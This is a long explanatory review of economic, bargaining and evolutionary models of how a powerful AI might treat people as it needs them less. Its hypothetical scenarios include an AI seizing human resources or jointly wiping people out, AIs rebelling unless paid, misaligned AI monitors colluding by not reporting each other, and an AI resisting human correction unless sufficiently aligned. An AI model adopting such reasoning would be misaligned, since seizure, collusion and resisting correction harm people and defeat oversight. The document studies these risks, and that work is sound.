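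*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) reports that language models discount the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people do. But people are very impatient on the questionnaire it used, which asks about modest sums and delays of days or months. If the same pattern continued for a year, the models would value $100 a year away at only about $40 to $60 today. That is far less patient than the first experiment suggests, and well below the 0.82 threshold. The preference was also unstable, as step-by-step reasoning made a smaller model more impatient and a larger one more patient.

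A patient AI can behave like an impatient one if its position is insecure. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95, but it expects a 15 per cent chance each year that people will shut it down or another AI will replace it. Next year's tax is worth about 0.81 times as much to it as this year's (0.95 × 0.85). This puts the AI just below the threshold, so it seizes everything. This is why Olson thinks subjects have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king". People could also make a ruling AI more destructive by trying to remove it, if their attempts had a realistic chance of success but usually failed.

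### When patience makes things worse

Some researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, because such systems would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire. In the worked example, lowering a ruling AI's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 makes it switch from taxing humans to looting them. Developers may be able to change how much an AI values the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted a small model's internal activity and made the odds that it chose a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times as high.

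Thompson's warning applies to an AI that already has power. An AI that cares only about this week has little reason to spend years acquiring power, which is why the proposal appeals to safety researchers. But people might give it power anyway, for example by putting it in charge of factories and electricity grids.

Before an AI has control, patience can instead make conflict more likely. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) study rivals who cannot sign lasting agreements to disarm and whose future strength depends on who wins a fight now. They show that these rivals are more likely to fight the more they care about the future, and found the same pattern in a laboratory experiment.

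Suppose a government and an equally strong AI share an output of 100 a year. In peace, each receives 50 and spends 10 on defence, leaving 40. A war would destroy half of one year's output. The winner would take the other half, then all 100 in every later year, with no need for defence. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the loser gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, peace is worth 80 to each side and war is worth 75, so neither attacks. With a discount factor of 0.9, peace is worth 400 and war 475. Patience favours war here because most of the gains from winning come in later years.

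*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents an earlier model in which conflict becomes more wasteful when resources could grow faster. If advanced AI were likely to bring very rapid growth, winning sole control early could be worth much more than it is at today's growth rates.

A patient AI also has more reason to replace human workers. Thompson's third game excludes this by allowing the AI only to trade, seize or tax. Suppose instead that it could spend 100 on robots that would take over the mines next year and yield 32 a year, compared with the 20 it collects in tax. The extra 12 a year repays the cost if the AI's discount factor is at least 100/112, or about 0.89. In this example, the AI loots people if its discount factor is below about 0.82, keeps taxing them if it is between about 0.82 and 0.89, and builds the robots if it is higher.

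Thompson also holds the value of human output constant, so the horizon objection never arises in his model.

### A rational slave-owner

Thompson acknowledges that the AI that spares human production in his third game may be a terrible ruler. It could own people's output without paying a market price for it, which he says would make it a slave-owner. He argues that self-interest would still be "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", because a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract over the long run, and would avoid torture that reduced output.

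*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, models cruelty that is profitable rather than gratuitous. An employer can invest in "guns", meaning anything that makes refusing a job more dangerous, such as armed guards or confiscating a worker's identity papers. The employer rewards workers when their work succeeds, and harder work succeeds more often, so it costs more in rewards. Guns let the employer offer less without losing the worker, which saves the most when workers work hard. In the model, coercion therefore always increases effort, though it leaves employer and worker worse off taken together.

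Workers with worse alternatives also face more coercion in this model. People under a single AI might therefore face a lot of coercion, since they would have nowhere else to go. A more productive employer uses more coercion too, so an AI that could make better use of human labour might treat its workers worse.

Coercion can also weaken Thompson's case for taxing. In his third game, the AI's takings fall sharply after a seizure because people stop producing much. If the AI could force them to keep working, s would be higher. In the worked example, raising s from 2 to 15 raises the threshold discount factor from 0.82 to 0.94. If s reached 20, no discount factor below 1 would make taxing better than seizing.

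Workers with rare skills might fare better. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that people avoid learning skills that are useful mainly to an employer who coerces them, because being more valuable to that employer brings more coercion. Coercion is therefore better suited to hard work that needs little training than to work that needs specialised skills. An AI short of experienced chip engineers would have more reason to offer decent terms to them than to people hauling ore.

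Even an AI that only taxed people might leave them less than the villagers kept in the grain example, where everyone paid the same rate. According to Olson, Stalin's regime used hidden taxation to take a larger share of output than any other regime had. Roughly, it took most of what people earned for ordinary work but let them keep more of what they earned for extra effort. A very capable AI could set different terms for each person and might take even more. It would also have little economic reason to support people who could never pay tax, such as many of the very old or seriously ill.

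### Paying an AI that does not need people

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI with no interest in resources that people hold. It would have little reason to rob them, but it might harm them as a side effect, for instance by polluting their air. He suggests people could pay the AI to do less damage. This follows the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people harmed by pollution can pay the polluter to cut it, provided that making and enforcing the agreement doesn't cost too much. If a cleaner process would cost the AI 10 and save people 100 in damage, any payment between those amounts would benefit both.

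Thompson adds that greater harms give people more incentive to find the money, but they may still have nothing to offer. An AI that could survive without people might want more land or computers, but a strong one could take them, and another might want nothing that people have. The proposal makes more sense for an AI that is self-sufficient but still too weak to easily take what it wants. Even then, the AI might learn that causing more pollution brings larger payments, and people would need a way to hold it to the agreement once they had paid.

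## A bargaining model of what happens as AI needs people less

In Thompson's model, the ruling AI spares human production partly because it expects to tax people forever. The calculation below extends the model to an AI that expects machines to replace people. It is not one of Thompson's results.

Suppose that each year there is a probability h that people become dispensable, and that from then on their output is worth nothing to the AI. Next year's tax then arrives only with probability 1 − h, so the AI values it at δ(1 − h) times this year's tax, where δ is its discount factor. The same applies to the little it could take each year after seizing everything. The condition for taxing becomes

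δ(1 − h) ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

In the earlier example, the AI could seize 100 at once (S), collect 20 a year in tax (T) or take 2 a year after a seizure (s), which gives a threshold of about 0.82. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 keeps taxing only if 1 − h is at least 0.82/0.95, or about 0.86. It therefore seizes everything once h exceeds about 14 per cent, which is when it expects to need people for less than about seven more years on average. Extra patience raises this limit only slightly, because even an AI with a discount factor of almost 1 would seize everything once h passed 18 per cent. An AI that shared Lee's median estimate of 50 years would put h at only about 1.4 per cent and would go on taxing.

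This assumes that the AI gets nothing from people once it stops needing them. In practice it could still take their land, machines and power stations, which gives it more reason to wait. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit on h depends on how much would be left to take:

| Value the AI could still seize later | It seizes everything now if h exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 50 | 29% |
| 100 | never |

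In the last row, the AI loses 5 by putting off the seizure for a year but collects 20 in tax. Once people are dispensable, the tax is worth nothing and waiting would still lose the AI 5, so it takes everything. The arrangement therefore ends in seizure if people still have something worth taking. People get some extra years, which could be valuable if they used them well.

### Dividing the resources

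In this calculation people stop being useful all at once, and the AI decides everything. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a gradual decline in people's usefulness, during which they and the AI bargain over resources. "Mutualism" is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Some people hope that humans and AI will need each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for humans whatever the AI cares about. Mohseni tests that hope by asking whether the bargain leaves people better off than they were before AI.

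There is one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. AI also makes the resources in human hands m times as productive as they used to be, and human welfare is

1 − e^(−mx),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Before AI, people had all the resources and m was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. This is the pre-AI baseline. If AI makes people 5 times as productive, they reach the same welfare with a fifth of the resources, and if it makes them 20 times as productive they need only a twentieth. In general they need a share of 1/m.

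The AI's output is its capability multiplied by its share of the resources, as long as people get enough to sustain their work and institutions. If they get less, its output falls to a fraction of that amount. Mohseni calls this fraction the AI's independence. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it loses nothing when they stop cooperating. Dependence is 1 minus independence.

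If the two sides fail to agree, each gets its disagreement point. The AI then has all the resources but works alone. People may end up below the pre-AI baseline, since they could lose a war or lose land and energy to an AI that outbids them. Bargaining theory predicts that neither side will accept less than its disagreement point, but it does not predict that people will keep as much as they had before the AI existed.

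### When exchange is enough

Take an AI that gives human welfare no weight. Working alone with all the resources, it produces

capability × independence.

If people cooperate and receive a share x, it produces

capability × (1 − x).

It prefers cooperation when 1 − x is greater than its independence, which means it will give up any share smaller than its dependence. People are better off than before AI if x is greater than 1/m. They also have to get the share that sustains their work, or the AI gains nothing from dealing with them. A split that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

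independence < 1 − the larger of (share people need, share that sustains their work).

If the AI's independence is 0.85, it would lose 15 per cent of its output without people, so it will give up at most 15 per cent of the resources. If people are 5 times as productive as before, they need 20 per cent, so no split benefits both sides. If they are 20 times as productive, they need only 5 per cent, and giving them any share between 5 and 15 per cent benefits both sides.

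| Human productivity compared with before AI | Share people need | Exchange can work while independence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | 0.67 |
| 5 times | 20% | 0.80 |
| 20 times | 5% | 0.95 |

These limits hold if the share of resources that keeps people working is no larger than the share they need. If keeping people working took 30 per cent of all resources, the last two limits would both drop to 0.70.

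The AI's capability multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out of the condition. With an independence of 0.7, an AI might produce 70 alone and 100 with human help, before giving humans their share. If it became a thousand times as capable, it would produce 70,000 alone and 100,000 with help. Human cooperation would still account for 30 per cent of its output, so the AI would still be willing to give humans as much as 30 per cent of the resources in return.

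This is less reassuring than it sounds. In Mohseni's formula, people multiply the AI's output, as a repair crew might by keeping a whole data centre running. In Restrepo's model economy, human work adds a roughly fixed amount to a growing total, so more machine compute is enough to reduce the AI's dependence on people. Mohseni treats capability and independence as separate quantities but assumes that they rise together.

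The condition also explains why comparative advantage does not guarantee that exchange will protect people. Comparative advantage implies only that people add something to the AI's output, so independence is below 1. Mohseni points out that they have to add more than the share of resources they need to live as well as before. If dependence fell to the tiny fraction that Restrepo's figures imply, exchange could protect only people who needed an even smaller share.

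### A strong bargainer

Even when a mutually beneficial split exists, the two sides may agree on a worse one for people. Mohseni uses a standard rule from bargaining theory, the Nash solution, in which the agreed share maximises

(people's gain)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain)^p.

Each side's gain is how much better off it is than at its disagreement point. The AI's bargaining power, p, is a number between 0 and 1 that covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

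Suppose that people are 5 times as productive as before, that they need 5 per cent of resources to keep working, and that a breakdown would cost them half their pre-AI welfare. The AI has an independence of 0.3, so it would lose 70 per cent of its output without them. Mohseni's formulas then give these agreements:

| AI's bargaining power | Share people get | Human welfare (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
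| 0.5 | 30% | 0.77 |
| 0.85 | 15% | 0.54 |
| Close to 1 | 8% | 0.32 |

In the last row people get 8 per cent, which is exactly their disagreement point. The AI could give them far more but doesn't need to, because they would accept this rather than let the talks fail. Even an AI that depended on people completely, with an independence of 0, would offer them the same share. If breakdown hurt people even more, their share could fall to the 5 per cent they need to keep working, much as a factory-farmed hen gets little more than it needs to keep laying.

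Mohseni follows one path along which AI becomes a thousand times as capable and also gains independence and bargaining power. People are 3 times as productive as before, so exchange could in principle protect them until the AI's independence reached 0.67. They fall below the baseline earlier, at about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power is already too high. He chose the shape of this path, so the numbers are only illustrative, but it is plausible that people's usefulness would stop protecting their standard of living well before they stopped being useful.

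Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A mutually beneficial split existed in 62 per cent of them, but without alignment the bargain left people above the baseline in only 37 per cent. People ended up above the baseline in more than 99 per cent of cases when independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all low, and in about 4 per cent when all three were high. These percentages depend on the ranges he picked and are not probabilities.

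### Threats as a second kind of leverage

People could also get better terms by being able to hurt the AI, for example by cutting its power or destroying its chips. Mohseni measures this threat as a fraction of what the AI could produce at best. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare will leave people above the baseline only if

dependence + threat > share people need.

Suppose people need 20 per cent of the AI's output, and the AI depends on them for only 10 per cent of it, so exchange alone can't protect them. If they could also destroy 15 per cent of its output, the total would be 25 per cent, and an AI that wanted to avoid a fight might leave them enough. But if the AI became ten times as capable and people could do no more damage than before, the threat would shrink to 1.5 per cent and the total to 11.5 per cent, which is less than they need. Capability does matter here, because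 people's power to do harm may not grow as fast as the AI's capability.

Once the AI no longer depends on people at all, the threat they pose must alone exceed the share they need. Mohseni does not count such a relationship as mutualism, since the AI would do better if people did not exist. It resembles Thompson's first game, in which the AI buys zinc because it fears punishment. The arrangement would be dangerous because the AI would always have a reason to find a way to disarm people.

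### Who has the leverage

The model so far treats people as one group, but in practice an AI could make groups of people compete with each other. Mohseni considers several identical groups that can each supply the input the AI needs. If one group asks for more than its disagreement point, which is what it would have without an agreement, another can offer to supply the input for slightly less and still gain. The bidding continues until the winning group gets only its disagreement point, however much the AI depends on the input.

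Two regions with equally good chip plants would still have to compete on price, even if the AI could not run for a month without new chips. If they formed a cartel and both kept to it, they could charge up to the full value of the chips. A single plant with no substitute could do the same. So the AI's dependence protects a supplier only when nobody can undercut it, and most people do work that somebody else could do.

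In another of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the computing supply chain. The elite stays above its pre-AI baseline without alignment until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. To do the same, the rest of the population already needs the AI to care a good deal about it when independence is 0.5. Most of this gap comes from assuming that ordinary people have less bargaining power and would suffer more from a conflict. When Mohseni gives them the same bargaining power and conflict losses as the elite, they need no alignment at 0.5 either.

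He applies this to proposals for controlling AI through chips and data centres. Such control gives leverage to whoever holds it, and everyone else then depends on how that group behaves. People could be better off on average than before AI, even if most of them were worse off.

Competition can also work in people's favour. If two or more AIs bid for human cooperation, they raise their offers until the winner gives up its entire gain. The human share then equals the AI's dependence, which is the most people could get, but it still falls to zero as dependence does. AIs that are copies of one model, or that belong to one developer, might not bid against each other.

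### How much an independent AI would have to care

When independence reaches 1, an AI that cares only about its own goal loses output with every unit of resources it leaves to people. They can then stay above the baseline through exchange only if the AI has some other motive. Mohseni gives it one by letting it maximise

(1 − alignment) × its own output + alignment × human welfare,

where alignment is a number between 0 and 1.

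An AI that holds all the bargaining power gives people more as long as the weighted gain to them exceeds the weighted loss to itself. Giving up a small amount of resources costs the AI its capability times that amount. At the pre-AI baseline, the same amount raises human welfare by m/e times as much, where e is about 2.72. So the AI leaves people above the baseline only if

alignment > capability ÷ (capability + m/e).

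| AI's capability | Alignment required if people are 5 times as productive | If they are 20 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

The more an AI could do with the resources, the more it has to care about people to leave them any. Reducing the AI's bargaining power would not help much. Mohseni proves that at a capability of 100, with people 5 times as productive, no bargaining rule can bring the required level of care below 0.97.

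A figure like 0.98 has no meaning outside the model, because it depends on the units used to measure the AI's output and human welfare. The trend towards 1 holds in any fixed units. The trend depends on the assumption that as the AI grows more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals.

He also considers an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction. If its alignment is 0.9 but only half of the stand-in tracks real welfare, it behaves like an AI with an alignment of 0.82. At a capability of 10, with people 5 times as productive, that is too low, although 0.9 would have been enough.

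### Whether growth would make people cheap to keep

A very rich civilisation could support eight billion people at trivial cost. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes such a future, in which human labour earns a vanishing share of income but people keep considerable purchasing power through capital, redistribution or a basic income. They would steadily lose influence over what the economy produced, and nearly all economic activity might end up serving AI operations.

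Mohseni agrees that growth shrinks the share of resources needed to keep people, but says this gives an indifferent AI no reason to keep them. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a billionaire who can easily spare $77 but has no reason to give it away.

Growth could do more for people if the AI cared about them a little. In Mohseni's formula, the required alignment stops rising if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability. The required alignment is 0.35 when the AI has a capability of 1 and people are 5 times as productive, and it is still 0.35 when the AI has a capability of 100 and people are 500 times as productive. Mohseni doubts that human needs could shrink this fast, because there is a limit to how much technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs. That seems right for bodies on Earth, though it is less obvious how soon the limit would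 apply.

### Whether an independent AI would leave people alone

Becoming less important to the economy could have advantages for people. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as this happens, it becomes easier for AIs to harm people but also "less important to do so". He compares people to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone's plans. Others might have a reason to fight hunter-gatherers if they ran the major governments.

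Barnett gives three reasons to expect that people would fare better than wild animals, which humans often kill by accident while clearing forests or building roads. People can negotiate and make agreements even when they contribute little to output. AIs might adopt norms against harming weaker agents, because each generation of AIs will one day be weaker than its successors. And people might enhance themselves or upload their minds to computers to keep up.

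Steven Byrnes, replying under the same post, expects that AIs that don't care about people would do better by jointly wiping people out and taking what they own. A deal could spare both sides a war, but he thinks its terms would get worse for people as the AIs' risk of losing fell and people had less to offer. Eventually the AIs might offer people a painless death in exchange for not resisting. He also doubts that norms would protect anyone in a population without the human urge to fit in, where rules would last only as long as someone could enforce them.

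Mohseni's model produces Byrnes's scenario when the AI is a strong bargainer and people's disagreement point is close to zero. Barnett replied that even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much value, and that people could still get something like a comfortable retirement. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this. His conclusion does not follow in Mohseni's model, because an independent AI can keep everything it creates.

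Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's objection. If an AI can get all it wants without touching what people have, a breakdown in bargaining ends the mutualism but leaves people no worse off than their baseline. People lose only if the AI wants their resources, which it could want without being hostile. An office worker has no reason to fight hunter-gatherers, but a mining company may want the land they live on. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for an AI with modest wants.

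### Goals that can be satisfied

It is uncertain whether AIs will have modest wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the argument that even ambitious systems would not generally benefit from having extreme rather than moderate power, but rejects it for many open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure.

Developers might be able to influence this. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In its main example, the AI's satisfaction with w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1. Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe by rebelling, and would get nothing if it failed. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will honour an offer of payment, about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day. An AI ten thousand times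 less averse to risk would want about $3.94 million, which could still be good value for superhuman work.

No payment can dissuade an AI from rebelling if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. If it has a 99 per cent chance of success and 95 per cent confidence in people's promises, even an infinite sum would give it an expected satisfaction of only 0.95, compared with nearly 0.99 from rebelling. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends making deals mainly with AIs whose rebellion would still have a real chance of failing, and suggests hiring them to help align their more powerful successors.

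*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes the related proposal that developers satisfy an AI's unintended wants when doing so would take very little. If an AI craved high scores from its graders, developers could promise it high scores whenever they had not caught it misbehaving. The post compares this to making sure people have enough to eat, since most people would steal food if they had no other way to get it. It warns that an AI that also wanted power might put all its effort into gaining it once its easily met wants were satisfied. It also says satiation is "not an indefinitely scalable solution", because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity could still take control.

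Mohseni repeated his 16,384 runs with an AI whose goal is satiable, meaning that it does not become more valuable as the AI's capability grows. None of these runs required an alignment of 0.9 or more, so in his model near-perfect alignment is required only for AIs with insatiable goals. But exchange still protected people in only the same 37 per cent of runs.

Even a satiable AI might object to people correcting it. Mohseni supposes that people value control over the AI as well as consumption, and that no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control. Let c be the weight they put on control, and r the chance that they will use it to change what the AI does. When the AI has all the bargaining power and its goal is at its maximum value of 1, it lets people keep control only if its alignment is at least r/(r + c). If c is 0.5, the requirement is 0.5 when r is 0.5, and rises to 0.67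 when correction is certain. So the more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it has to care about them to accept their oversight. Someone content with a comfortable retirement and no control over the AI could ignore this condition, which may explain part of the disagreement with Barnett.

### What Mohseni assumes

Mohseni's model describes what happens if AI becomes independent. He assumes that AI will become independent as it becomes more capable, that its bargaining power will grow, that conflict will become more damaging to people, and that people's threats will shrink relative to what the AI can produce. He gives reasons for these assumptions, such as robots taking over the supply chain for computing, but does not derive the assumptions from the model.

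Korinek and Suh consider two possibilities that affect whether AI could stop needing people. If there is no upper limit on the complexity of the tasks people do, there will always be some that machines cannot yet do. If the limits of the human brain cap that complexity, machines with enough compute will eventually do all of them. A cap seems more likely because the brain is finite, but machines might be a long way from reaching it in some kinds of work.

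*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work could be like this. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, often require far more computation than mathematics or logic, which they find hard. The paper relaxes Restrepo's assumption that all kinds of work are equally hard to automate. In its version of the model, essential physical tasks can stay with people for a long time, or forever if compute stops growing or the tasks need an infinite amount of it. Labour then keeps a positive share of income even as the economy grows.

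If this is right, the AI's dependence could remain high for decades, and the condition for exchange might hold throughout. People could still do badly. Nearly everyone can handle objects, so workers doing this would be unusually easy to undercut. An AI that needed a hundred million workers could choose from billions. Unless workers organised, they might get little more than their disagreement point, however much the AI needed their work.

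Mohseni's results also differ in how much bargaining theory they require. Exchange requires only that some split would benefit both sides, and the 0.97 minimum holds under any bargaining rule, so neither result depends on the Nash solution. The finding that a strong bargainer can push people below the baseline does depend on how the two sides settle on a share. Most of the results treat the AI as a single party. When Mohseni lets different versions of the AI compete, less aligned ones spread unless something reliably punishes them.

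## Evolutionary models of AI that depends on people

In Thompson's and Mohseni's models, the AI weighs what people are worth to it. Evolutionary models leave out that reasoning and assume only that AI systems behave in different ways, that new systems behave much like the ones they came from, and that some kinds are copied more than others. Helping people then becomes common if the systems that do it multiply faster, for whatever reason. An AI population could therefore keep helping people even if none of its systems had a goal that concerned them, and the behavior could disappear without any system deciding to turn against people.

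### Why a mixture can grow fastest

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple hypothetical example of a lineage, meaning a population of copies of one AI. In each generation, every copy either finishes its task or follows a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the same choice for every copy in a given generation, favouring the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in the other 20 per cent. Only copies that made the rewarded choice leave copies of themselves.

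A copy that always chooses the task wins 80 per cent of the time, the best a single copy can do. But if every copy in the lineage does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, because growth multiplies across generations and a single zero erases all earlier growth. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 per cent of its copies choosing the task and 20 per cent following the rule, even though its average copy wins only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

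### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao apply this idea to AI that depends on people. Copies in a lineage run on the same learned parameters and often the same infrastructure, so one fault or power failure can stop them all. In the model, a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. Most cycles are normal, but occasionally there is a shock and the copies need someone to restore them.

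Each copy can put all its earnings into making more copies, or spend some of them on a service to people, such as public health. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned", but they are describing only the copy's behavior, not its goals, so "helpful" is clearer here. Helping slows a copy's growth in normal cycles, but it improves the copy's chance of being restored if people prefer to restore the copies that helped them.

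In the simplest case, people restore every helpful copy and no others, and AI cannot restore itself. Let f be the share of the lineage that helps, p the chance of a shock in each cycle, and c the fraction of its new copies that a helper gives up. A copy that doesn't help leaves m copies in a normal cycle, and a restored copy leaves h copies after a shock. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

(1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)] + p × log(hf).

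The first term covers normal cycles, where helping is a cost, and the second covers shocks, where only helpers survive. If shocks are rarer than the cost of helping (p < c), growth is fastest when

f = p/c.

If the chance of a shock is 5 per cent, helping means giving up 10 per cent, m is 1.5 and h is 1, the best share is 0.05/0.10, or half.

| Share that helps | Growth in a normal cycle | Loss in a shock | Long-run growth per cycle |
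|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | everything | dies out |
| 10% | 48.5% | 90% | 30% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 35% | nothing | 33% |

After 100 cycles with five shocks, the lineage in which half the copies help is about five times as large as the lineage in which all the copies help.

### Two thresholds

People will sometimes restore the wrong copies. Let s be their accuracy, so that they restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. At 50 per cent they are choosing at random. AI may also be able to restore itself to some extent. Let R be its capacity to do so as a fraction of people's capacity. The share of helpers that grows fastest is then

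p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + R)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. With the same shocks and costs as before, an accuracy of 90 per cent and an R of 0.1 reduce the best share from 50 to 26 per cent.

This gives two thresholds. Below a minimum accuracy, helping does not pay even if AI cannot restore itself at all:

minimum accuracy = [(1 − p)c + p] ÷ [(1 − p)c + 2p].

Above a maximum level of self-restoration, it does not pay even if people never make a mistake:

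maximum R = p ÷ [(1 − p)c].

| Chance of a shock per cycle | Best share of helpers under ideal conditions | Minimum accuracy | Maximum R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 0.53 |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 0.10 |

These figures assume that helping lowers an AI's fitness by 10 per cent. In the middle row, selection stops favouring help once AI can restore itself a fifth as well as people can, which could happen long before it is self-sufficient. More reliable data centres would have a similar effect, because AI would need to be restored less often.

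A lineage could also give up some growth to build its own backups. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours whichever form of protection protects it more for the same loss of growth. As backup technology improves, helping therefore stops abruptly rather than gradually.

People can strengthen the incentive by rewarding AI in normal cycles too, for instance with money or hardware. If the reward is a fraction B of a copy's normal growth, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps when

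(2s − 1) × B ≥ c.

With an accuracy of 90 per cent and a cost of 10 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. The reward works even if shocks are rare and AI can restore itself. But it has to be a fraction of what AI already earns, so it would become more expensive as AI grew richer.

### Benefits that every lineage shares

The dependence on people that reassured Butler does not by itself favour helpful lineages, because unhelpful ones also benefit from a healthy society without helping to maintain it. If people restore copies at random and helping reduces a lineage's relative size by 5 per cent each cycle, a fully helpful lineage shrinks to about 8 per cent of its original size relative to an unhelpful one over 50 cycles. Lo and Zhao treat 50 cycles as roughly one human generation. Helping has to benefit the lineage that does it, so the model depends heavily on people restoring copies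 from helpful lineages.

### How human support can weaken

A growing AI population can weaken the incentive to keep human society working, even without new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount, each copy receives less as the number of copies rises. In the case with a 5 per cent chance of a shock and perfect accuracy, if AI can restore itself 5 per cent as well as people can (R = 0.05), the best share of helpers is about 45 per cent. When the AI population is ten times as large, R rises to 0.5 and the best share falls below 3 per cent. At eleven times the original population, the best share is zero.

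AI permanently stops helping people only if it can keep growing without them. Otherwise, shocks keep shrinking the AI population, and helping can become worthwhile again. Dilution also depends on the kind of repair AI needs. A technician can work in only one data centre at a time, whereas a software patch can fix every copy that needs it.

People might also stop checking which systems helped them. Lo and Zhao compare people who use some of their resources to check carefully with people who restore AI systems at random. If both groups benefit equally from helpful AI, the checkers gradually die out because they have used resources that the others kept. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people check to make helping worthwhile for AI. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock, about 71 per cent of people would have to check without error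 before selection favoured any help from AI.

This part of the model is less convincing because it treats checking as a trait that people inherit. A government could pay inspectors out of taxes without waiting several generations. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real human responses depend on more complex institutions.

In these models, people's ability to manage without AI faces a similar problem. If staying independent puts people at a disadvantage, selection preserves it in a share of people equal to the chance of an AI failure per human generation divided by the size of that disadvantage. A 3 per cent chance and a 30 per cent disadvantage give a share of 10 per cent. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people would be in a position to restrict it.

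### Some help, but too little

Selection might favour some help but not enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity increases human population growth, that the rest reduces it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they can get, the share of helpers that people need is

harm ÷ (harm + benefit),

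where harm is the effect of a unit of unhelpful activity and benefit the effect of a unit of helpful activity. If the harm is half the benefit, people need a third of AI activity to be helpful. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost, selection favours at most a fifth. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population shrinks towards zero while some AI systems are still doing useful things for it.

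Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameters in which people only restored AI and AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured some help for people in 8 per cent of them, and enough to meet people's needs in 2.4 per cent. Adding a reward worth 20 per cent of normal growth raised the 2.4 per cent figure to 36 per cent. The parameter ranges were illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities.

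Luck can also affect the outcome. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI, which made it more worthwhile for AI to help people, and this help made the population grow. All 1,000 runs started from the same position, and the population began growing in this way within ten generations in 52 per cent of them. It did so in a run with five shocks in the first generation but not in one with a single shock, because AI multiplied too fast before helping people had become worthwhile.

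### When AI cannot restore itself

People have more protection if AI has no way to restore itself. A smaller human population can restore less AI, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. AI then does less harm, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population does not decline to zero in this case if there is a limit to how much AI can affect human growth. In one simulation, only a fifth of AI activity was helpful, less than people needed, and the two populations repeatedly collapsed and recovered.

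This protects people's survival, though they could still suffer terrible declines. It also assumes that the harm is gradual, because the limit on AI's influence rules out an AI that kills everybody at once. Such an AI would not survive the next shock, but natural selection cannot act on future consequences, so it could not prevent the killing. An AI that understood its own dependence on people might hold back, for the reasons Thompson's models describe.

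### Sanctions against misaligned variants

Mohseni also considers competition between AI variants, but without shocks. Each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave some for people and misaligned ones leave none, so misaligned variants spread if

chance of detection × fraction of resources removed < share that aligned variants leave to people.

Suppose aligned variants keep 80 per cent of what they have and leave 20 per cent to people. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30 per cent of what those variants have, the expected sanction is 15 per cent. Misaligned variants then keep 85 per cent on average and displace the aligned ones. If monitors catch 80 per cent of the misaligned variants, the expected sanction rises to 24 per cent, so they keep only 76 per cent on average and die out.

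The result changes if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors do not report anyone. In this example, an 80 per cent detection rate is then enough only while fewer than about 17 per cent of the variants are misaligned. Above that tipping point, detection becomes too weak and the misaligned variants take over. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

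Sanctions here include a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it. Even if all the AIs care about people to some degree, each would rather another AI gave to them. If the AIs' growth depends on how much they keep, a single insufficiently aligned AI with some resources is enough to eventually reduce the human share to the pre-AI baseline or lower.

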